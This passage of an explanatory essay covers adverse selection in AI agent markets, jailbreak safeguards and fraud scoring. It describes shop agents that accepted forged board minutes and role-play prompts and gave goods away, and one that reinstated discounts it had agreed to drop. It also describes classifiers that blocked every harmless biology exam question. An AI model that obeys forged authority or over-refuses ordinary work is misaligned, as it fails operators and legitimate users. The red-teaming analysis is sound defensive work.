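*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a similar market in which buyers can also see whether a seller has backed its claims with a warrant. In a simulation, researchers can change one rule at a time, which helps them find out whether sellers deceive because they can or because the rules reward it. But researchers also choose how many sellers are dishonest and what those sellers know, so a simulation can show how a model copes with a given mix of counterparties but not what mix a real market would attract.

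### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then haggled on the company's messaging system for a week without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 trades worth just over $4,000, and employees brought in their goods to exchange.

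The company also ran three other versions of the market for research. In two of the four versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

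People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated deals by the two models at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction, and the participants were colleagues trading in a friendly setting.

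The price gaps reflect bargaining skill. An owner knew the same things about a bike whichever model sold it, so comparing prices for the same item largely removes the effect of private information. To measure adverse selection, the researchers would have needed to check whether sellers' agents failed to mention faults and whether buyers were disappointed with their purchases. Telling agents to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction.

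Unequal skill could still lead to adverse selection. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though the items differed. If strong agents could recognise weak ones, they would have a reason to seek out the weak ones. A company that announced which model did its buying might then deal mostly with the sellers best able to exploit it.

### A shop that customers could talk to

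Anthropic's *Project Vend* gave a model more control over prices. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, and the shop lost money. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while staff from a partner company, Andon Labs, did the physical work.

The largest loss came from metal cubes, which became a craze after an employee asked for one made of tungsten. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold many of them at a loss. Adverse selection can do the most damage when a seller quotes without knowing its costs. Suppose a shop quotes for ten items and its errors cancel out, with five quotes $20 above cost and five $20 below. Customers who look up the prices elsewhere order only the five underpriced items, and the shop loses $100. Some of Claudius's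 customers may not have checked prices elsewhere, and an enthusiast who wanted a cube at any price would have cost it just as much.

Claudius also made mistakes that did not depend on customers being informed. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, and sold cola for $3 next to a fridge where it was free. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was staff, Claudius agreed to drop the codes, but brought them back within days.

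The December update to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare prices with a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research a product before giving a quote, which led it to quote higher prices and longer delivery times. Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes, and weeks with a loss became rare.

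A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The instructions also improved, and customers grew tired of asking for deals, so the profits can't show how much any one measure helped.

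The shop remained exposed to people who knew more than it did. An engineer asked to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of the wholesale prices it had found. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would. The quote was the shop's best estimate, with no margin. Someone who expected onions to reach $0.80 could have made $60, and someone who expected a fall would not have asked. The shop dropped the plan only after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Staff also tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price, which required only looking up that price.

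### The Wall Street Journal's trial

In November 2025, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern's account, republished in To Vima, says nearly 70 of them tried to get free goods. One spent more than 140 messages convincing the first version that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then declared a giveaway. Another invented a company rule and told the shop to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It had also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish to give away, and it was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

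The second version, with Seymour Cash in charge, held out for a while. Then a journalist produced a forged document and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. The two agents discussed and accepted the documents, then made everything free again.

The journalists did not need to know that a price was wrong, because they could get the shop to change it. Colleagues who had said nothing could then take free snacks too. This is still selection in a broad sense, since the underlying model never changed and the journalists searched for messages that worked, as people do with jailbreaks. But neither agent had really committed to its prices if a forged document could change them, and a better estimate of what snacks are worth would not have helped. A limit in the checkout software that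 the agent could not override, such as a ban on selling below cost, would have stopped most of the giveaways.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents lost track of their goals as the conversation grew longer. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the models its customers use. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how often a current commercial system would give in.

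Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) dates the opening of its AI-managed shop in San Francisco to April 2026. By September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) had relayed a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes better results at a café in Stockholm. Neither outcome is much evidence about adverse selection, because the shop had no customers who could exploit its prices and the café sells mostly standard goods to people who want coffee.

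### Language models as dealers

Researchers have put language models into simulated financial markets, mainly as traders. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), models from Anthropic and Google traded with a dealer who kept a fixed spread of 0.5% around a reference price. The other traders bought and sold at random. As models replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. That is good for the market but bad for the dealer, because informed customers replace benign ones.

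In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), models posted their own offers to buy or sell, and prices settled less reliably than they do among people. The test follows a classic experiment in which each trader knows what the good is worth to him, so the problem was trading skill. Oberle and colleagues simulated dealers that set both a bid and an ask, but those dealers learned by trial and error and were not language models.

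There seem to be few or no trials in which a language model quotes buying and selling prices to better-informed customers. A simple trial could use the earlier example of a share worth either 0 or 100. If the model is told that 10% of customers know the value, it should offer to buy at 45 and sell at 55, then raise both prices by about 5 after a customer buys. Quoting 50 for both would mean the model had not accounted for what a customer's decision to trade reveals about the value. It could also set the right opening prices but fail to use that information to change them after a trade.

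Researchers could test whether a model declines to bid when it should by letting it make a single offer to the owner of one of Akerlof's used cars. The right choice would be to make no offer. Both puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so researchers would need to disguise them.

A model that passed the test would have been told what share of customers were informed, but a live service has to estimate that share while people look for its mistakes. People who can earn a living from those mistakes have more reason to keep looking than the Anthropic employees who tried to trick the shop in Project Vend. After some months, Anthropic noticed that the employees were losing interest and brought in journalists to keep up the pressure.

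## Tests and operating records of safeguards against jailbreaks

Safeguards against jailbreaks, like Anthropic's shop, need testers who are determined to break them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero.

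Developers often test a safeguard with a fixed list of known attacks. This measures the safeguard before anyone has picked attacks to exploit it, so a good score is a poor guide to how well it will work once people study it. A bad score does show that the safeguard is weak, and a developer can rerun the list after each update to check that nothing has got worse.

A test by adaptive attackers is conclusive only when they succeed. If they fail, the developer learns only that their skill, time and money were not enough, and hours alone are a poor measure of that effort. Before releasing its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses in the safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another partner tried 30 publicly known techniques, and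 none got the model to help with a harmful cybersecurity request in a single message. This result should count for less than the institute's because the techniques were a fixed list.

### Classifiers that refuse

Some developers check requests and answers with classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block, mainly to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model used the rules to write examples of harmful and harmless text, and the researchers trained the classifiers on these. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

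On 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. An earlier version, not the one these figures describe, withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests for everyday use.

Anthropic opened the newer version to public attack in February 2025. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages. Four participants got past the safeguards on all eight test questions, and one of the four did so with a universal jailbreak.

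*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. It checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A first check, which uses little compute, covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more. If the first check uses 2 units of compute, the second uses 100, and one exchange in 200 needs both, the average is 2.5 units per exchange, a fortieth of the compute needed to run the second check on everything. False alarms at the first stage only add computing time, since the second stage can still let the answer through.

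The real system used about one-fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. It refused 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the detail that an unprotected model would give.

Even if the system refuses only 0.05% of benign requests, that is about 5,000 refusals in ten million requests. If one request in 100,000 comes from a misuser, those ten million include 100 harmful requests, so the system refuses about 50 benign requests for every harmful one it could catch. By the *pH* rule, this can still be worthwhile if the harm is large enough.

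### Who gets refused

Fable 5's classifiers look for a much wider range of requests, covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. At launch, they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable with 0.38% of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If each session has 20 requests, and each request is equally likely to trigger the classifiers, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests.

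Some users trigger the classifiers far more often than others. In a small informal test, seconds0 gave 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, to Fable 5. The classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

| System | What the figure counts | Refused or redirected |
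|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers, 2025 | Extra refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points |
| Their successor, 2026 | Refusals on real traffic | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 at launch | Sessions with at least one intervention | Under 5% |
| Fable 5, outside test | 120 harmless exam questions | 36% |
| Fable 5, outside test | 15 high-school biology questions | 100% |

The test deliberately included subjects that the classifiers were likely to block, so the 36% is not an estimate for a typical user. But even if the overall rate was low, a biology teacher could have found the model almost useless for work. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers intervened in every one, the overall rate could still be under 5%.

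In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. Anthropic calls the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block a "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for the model's cybersecurity classifiers as much larger than in any earlier launch. Benign users have some requests refused so that the classifiers can better stop malicious users, much as a dealer's ordinary customers pay a margin that protects the dealer against better-informed ones.

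In August, Anthropic cut its biology classifier's interventions by about 85%. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. The classifier still intervenes on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers probably account for a larger share of the remaining interventions.

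The definition of a false positive can make progress hard to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports a wider safety margin for cybersecurity but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It defines false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block". On a strict reading, this excludes harmless requests that fall inside the deliberate margin, although the users who sent them would still consider them false refusals. Anthropic could resolve this ambiguity by publishing the share of benign requests that its classifiers block for any reason, broken down by subject.

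### Partial answers and weaker models

A developer can also limit how much help the model gives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. The new method instead scores the model's answer, rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. For example, a model asked about a dangerous disease might explain how it spreads but leave out laboratory methods. OpenAI found that the change made the model more helpful and its remaining safety failures less severe.

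When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 answer it and notified the user. This reduces the harm from false alarms. If the weaker model gives a benign user 80% of the benefit, a false alarm takes away 20% of the benefit instead of all of it, so five times as many false alarms cause the same total loss. Routing may therefore have encouraged Anthropic to accept such a wide safety margin.

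A misuser whose request is routed to a weaker model can still use that model, so routing removes only the stronger model's extra ability. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its classifiers send the work to Opus 4.8. By August the weaker model was Opus 5, which is better at finding software flaws, though Anthropic rates it far behind Mythos 5 (Fable 5 with fewer safeguards) at exploiting them. Misusers also gain each time the operator upgrades the weaker model, so that model needs safeguards strong enough for its own abilities.

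### Vetted users and resold accounts

A biologist developing a vaccine may need the help that a classifier blocks. Anthropic therefore releases the same model under two names, with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that do beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens, whereas a dealer might have offered the vetted group a narrower margin.

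Vetting works only if the operator has the right information about its users in advance. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to stop foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A user's claim in conversation is no substitute for a check. The September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

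Even a thorough check establishes only who opened an account. Suppose an operator vets 10,000 users and one in 1,000 resells access, each to 50 misusers. The ten resold accounts then serve 500 misusers, nearly 5% of the people using the service, even though 99.9% of account holders are honest. Vetting has then concentrated misusers where the safeguards are weakest. Bettors get around a bookmaker's limits in the same way when they use friends' accounts. The operator can limit how much each account uses and look for patterns that don't fit a single person or laboratory, but a misuser who buys a little-used account and makes few requests will be hard to spot.

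The checks take up legitimate researchers' time and cause some to lose access. In August, Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic said in a notice about its support for scientists that biologists and chemists would be limited to its Opus models for the time being, and that it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was setting up with the US government. By September, a Life Sciences Verification Program was open. Established institutions can probably complete such an application more easily than unaffiliated researchers, so access may depend on affiliation as well as risk.

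Benchmark averages barely reflect the burden that safeguards place on legitimate users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on one set of scientific tasks, and attributes such gaps to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. A virologist may spend most of the working day on tasks of that kind.

### Flags, bans and memory

In the earlier example, an operator that banned everyone its classifier flagged would ban about 50 benign users for every misuser. Waiting for several flags works better. If a benign user sends 200 requests a month and each has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of three or more flags in a month is only about 1.5 in 10,000, while someone who keeps trying to get past the safeguards will soon be flagged that many times.

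This arithmetic assumes that false flags occur at random. Judging by the exam questions, a biology teacher using Fable 5 in June would have received three flags in three requests. The operator therefore has to compare a user's flags with the normal rate for that kind of work, which again requires knowing something about the user.

The operator must also keep requests to look for patterns across them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before people use them at scale. If someone spreads an attack over several months, the early requests may be deleted before the later ones arrive. Retention is also a drawback for benign businesses with confidential data. Anthropic is developing a version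 of the monitoring that runs on data stored in the customer's own systems.

### Fable 5's nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a US government export control order covering foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirms that access was restored worldwide and calls the settlement a fragile truce.

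The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that many other models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By that account, the technique gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. The government has not published its reasoning in comparable detail, so the public record is mostly Anthropic's side.

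Anthropic says that the technique unlocked only work in the safety margin, which the classifiers block even though it is unlikely to be dangerous. A wide margin gives early warning, because people testing the safeguards will often gain access to harmless work first. But it also means that more of their findings count as jailbreaks. An outsider who hears only that someone bypassed the safeguards cannot tell whether the result is serious.

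Within 18 days of the order, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Quick repairs usually have this effect, because a developer with only one example of a failure has to block a broad range of similar requests. The 99% figure comes from a fixed test of the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block what an attacker tries next. US government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

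By September, Anthropic was letting all Fable 5.1 users look for flaws in source code, which is close to what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Finding flaws is routine defensive work, so blocking it had hindered defenders. The episode suggests that agreeing on which answers are dangerous can be harder than stopping a particular one.

After the shutdown, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is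 creating a team to watch for reports around the clock. One repair within 18 days, during negotiations with a government, is too little evidence to show how fast Anthropic could move in an emergency, or whether it could match the daily retraining in Clymer and colleagues' example.

### Why jailbreaks go unreported

A developer may learn of a jailbreak only if the finder reports it, whereas a dealer learns from every trade that his price was wrong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that finders often have no safe way to report jailbreaks. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete reporting routes. To report a jailbreak that involves chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must first be accepted into a bounty programme, which pays for reports, and sign a non-disclosure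 agreement. These agreements cover even problems that the developer has already fixed, and it is unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

Other companies offer less to people who report jailbreaks. Google directs them to the feedback buttons in its products, saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also found that the buttons gave them no way to describe a method and no assurance that anyone would act. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

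Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers' silence is partly deliberate. A written record of a known danger could help someone sue the developer for negligence. Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, usually by unpublished criteria, and a company that promotes its safeguards has a reason to give low grades.

Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to the pressure on Anthropic after the June shutdown. But the programme doesn't pay for findings, so if criminals would pay $20,000 for a jailbreak, it will mainly receive reports from people who would never have sold one to them.

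In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on one that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would receive jailbreaks all year, grade them by a common standard, and warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would pay finders from a fund financed by the developers and let them publish after a limited period. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the existing centre for software flaws.

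Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Their evidence is largely company rules and their own experience, so it cannot show how many serious jailbreaks go unreported. A clearinghouse would also be an attractive target for thieves because it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks. Still, it is easy to check whether a company has a suitable channel for reports, and cheap to add one if it doesn't. A company could start with a monitored address and a published standard.

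### What to keep secret

Some secrecy is justified. A published jailbreak can do harm until the developer fixes it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential even after the fix. Publishing detailed classifier rules also helps attackers decide where to look for weaknesses. But hidden rules rarely stay hidden, so security researchers, including Nasr and colleagues, usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

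When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it hid some of its safeguards' interventions from customers. If they used the model for certain work on developing advanced language models, Anthropic limited its effectiveness without telling them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the system card's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Attackers who don't know they have triggered a safeguard have nothing to adjust to, but benign customers don't know either and may spend days on poor results that they blame on their own work. The practice also conflicted with Anthropic's published wish that Claude make clear when it is holding something back.

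After criticism, the company made these interventions visible. It told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. It now openly sends flagged requests to a weaker model. An operator can tell people when a classifier has acted on their request and still keep private how the classifier works.

The main argument for outside testing is that developers miss flaws and have reasons to play down the ones they find. Before launch, government bodies, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards. Within three days of the release, the government had received a report of a technique that the safeguards failed to block. Pre-release testers can't match the number or variety of people who try a public system, which is a reason to keep paying for tests after launch.

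Outside testers don't need to publish everything they see. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards so officials can test them before release. A government tester can demand changes that a contractor can't. But the government can also take a model offline, so a developer may be reluctant to volunteer doubtful cases unless both sides have agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown.

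## Field evidence from fraud, credit and benefit claims

An operator that keeps its rules private can rarely measure how much the secrecy helps. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this for a system that paid people in Kenya according to how they used their phones. That system was simpler than a chatbot's safeguards.

They modelled it on lending apps, which use a person's phone records to decide whether to offer a small loan. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Borrowers have good reason to study how these apps decide. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

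### What it costs to fool a phone app

The researchers gave 1,557 adults in Nairobi an app that recorded their calls, texts, app use and other activity. Financial regulations prevented real lending, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment so that the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In others, the app rewarded a single behaviour, for example by paying 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, so they could attribute changes in phone use to the reward.

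The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour by *d* actions is ½*cd*², where *c* measures how hard that behaviour is to change. Someone who earns *b* cents per action does best by adding *b*/*c* actions. For outgoing texts, *c* is about 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text adds about 29 texts a week. For outgoing calls, *c* is 0.48, and the same reward adds about two calls. Incoming calls are roughly twice as hard to change as outgoing ones, because someone else has to make them.

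A rule can correct for manipulation if everyone games it equally, as the lender's higher threshold did for ordinary applicants. But in the experiment, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, so a rule that rewards calls partly rewards skill at gaming it.

### The price of disclosure

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to participants whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. Some faced an ordinary rule fitted to normal behaviour, while others faced a manipulation-aware rule designed to predict accurately once people had responded to it.

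The ordinary rule for income added 0.63 cents for each call a person made and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The manipulation-aware rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.11 cents, because people can easily change how many texts they send. It also deducted 0.12 cents for each evening text, sent or received.

Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the formula and could use a calculator to work out what they would earn. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the payments, averaged over the characteristics the app tried to guess.

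| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the manipulation-aware rule and disclosing it would give an operator an error 9.3% higher than that of the secret ordinary rule, though the sampling error is large and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 18%. The manipulation-aware rule did about 11% worse when disclosed than when kept secret.

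The estimates also changed between drafts. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), anticipating manipulation cut the loss from disclosure from 23% to about 8%. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), it cut the loss from 17% to 6%. The reduction was more than half in every version.

When people could not see the formula, their average behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in only 39% of cases, compared with 75% when they could. But the researchers kept the formula secret better than most lenders could. Nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later faced a secret rule for the same characteristic (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix to the journal version). A lender whose rules are already leaking would therefore lose less by publishing them than the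 experiment suggests.

A real lender could also lose more because applicants choose where to apply, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did, and some may come because they have heard that its rule is easy to beat. The researchers recruited the participants and assigned their rules, so the experiment measures how much people manipulate a rule but not adverse selection among applicants.

The rules were also weak to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income. In the baseline data, predicting the average income for everyone would have increased the error by only about 1%. An operator should therefore check that a rule like this is worth using before deciding whether to publish it.

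Lenders often respond to manipulation by retraining, which is their form of repricing. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, an ordinary rule that was repeatedly retrained performed almost as well as the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds, then got worse. Each new rule corrected for the previous round of manipulation but did not account for the manipulation it would cause.

Measuring manipulation costs by experiment is expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people to guess them. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30), but they still helped in a simulation of the disclosed income rule, where using them cut the error from $3.88 to $3.64. Using the measured costs cut it to $3.59. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference.

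According to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), Kenya's national health scheme asks people dozens of questions about how they live and what they own, predicts their income and charges them a percentage of it. People therefore gain by appearing poorer than they are. If many of them understate what they own and the government raises the percentage to make up the lost revenue, those who answer honestly will pay more.

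### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombian officials interviewed households about their housing, utilities, education and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that scores began to bunch just below the threshold when local officials received the formula.

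The government distributed the formula some time after July 1997. A sharp drop in the number of families scoring just above 47 appeared in 1998 and grew in later years. Camacho and Conover (2010), in a working version that covers about 18 million people, also looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They found about 415,000 people in such families, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with only half of people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31.

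The identical answers often listed the same supervisor and data-entry clerk, which suggests that officials produced them, rather than families copying their neighbours. Local politicians had a motive, since voters wanted the insurance. The bunching was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive, and there is weaker evidence that it was smaller where newspapers and community groups kept watch.

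Camacho and Conover had no comparison group of municipalities that never received the formula. Over the same period, families were also learning that an interview alone did not qualify them, so demand for low scores was probably rising anyway. But household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained from a low score, showed no jump at 47, so a change in the economy is an unlikely explanation.

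Björkegren and colleagues estimated in their 2020 draft that the manipulation cost 7% of Colombia's health and social security budget. A manipulation-aware formula would probably have done little to prevent it, because an official who controlled the records could change any answer with almost no effort, whereas a Kenyan participant had to make real phone calls to raise his score. Independent data are a better defence. Miller (2013), who studied the insurance scheme's effects, recalculated scores from separate household surveys because the official ones were unreliable. An operator whose AI system decides claims from forms that staff or agents fill in should compare a sample of those forms with records from another source.

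### Which insurance claims to investigate

An insurer can check whether a claim is true before paying, but checking every claim would cost too much. In *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) used theft and collision claims from a large European car insurer to work out which claims to investigate. The average claim cost €1,284 and an investigation cost €280. The company estimated that 8% of claims were fraudulent.

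The study found 13 warning signs that were more common in fraudulent claims. Each is either present or absent, which gives 8,192 possible combinations. The researchers ranked the combinations by how much more often each occurs in fraudulent claims than in honest ones. A claim has about a 21% chance of being fraudulent if its combination is three times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones, and about a 47% chance if it is ten times as common.

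Suppose an investigation costs €280 and always finds the truth, and each fraudulent claim it catches saves the insurer €1,284. The investigation pays for itself when the chance of fraud is above 280/1,284, or 21.8%. Dionne and colleagues prove that the insurer should often investigate less suspicious claims too, because investigations deter other fraudsters. If 15% of a group of claims are fraudulent, investigating 100 of them costs €28,000 and saves €19,260, a loss of €8,740. The insurer still gains overall if the investigations deter at least seven other false claims.

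Like the inspector who promises random checks, the insurer has to carry out the checks it committed to even when individual ones lose money. Dionne and colleagues therefore advise against running the investigation unit as a profit centre. Paying investigators a fixed bonus for each fraud they find would also lead them to concentrate on the easiest targets.

The inspector in the earlier example checked claims at random because they all looked alike to him. The insurer can instead investigate every claim above a fixed level of suspicion. Fraudsters still can't be sure whether they will be investigated, because they can't fully control which warning signs their claims will show.

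With the best threshold, the insurer investigates 9.23% of claims, which include 67% of the fraudulent ones and 4% of the honest ones. Out of 500,000 claims, it investigates about 27,000 fraudulent claims and 19,000 honest ones. Without investigations, it would pay out about €51 million on fraudulent claims. After paying for the investigations, the insurer saves €21 million of that, or 41%.

The estimate leaves out deterrence, which would increase the saving, but it also assumes that investigators never make mistakes and counts suspected frauds as proven. It compares the policy with paying every claim unchecked. The company already had investigators, so its actual gain from adopting the scores would have been smaller.

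### Learning from payments a filter would block

Card processors face the censored feedback described earlier. A cardholder can dispute a payment that went through, but a declined payment produces no dispute.

Some processors therefore approve a small random share of the payments their filters would block. The share can depend on the filter's score. For example, if a filter would block 8,000 moderately suspicious payments and 2,000 highly suspicious ones, the processor might let through 10% of the first group and 1% of the second.

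| Group | Payments the filter would block | Let through | Found fraudulent | Estimated fraud in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately suspicious | 8,000 | 800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Highly suspicious | 2,000 | 20 | 19 | 1,900 |

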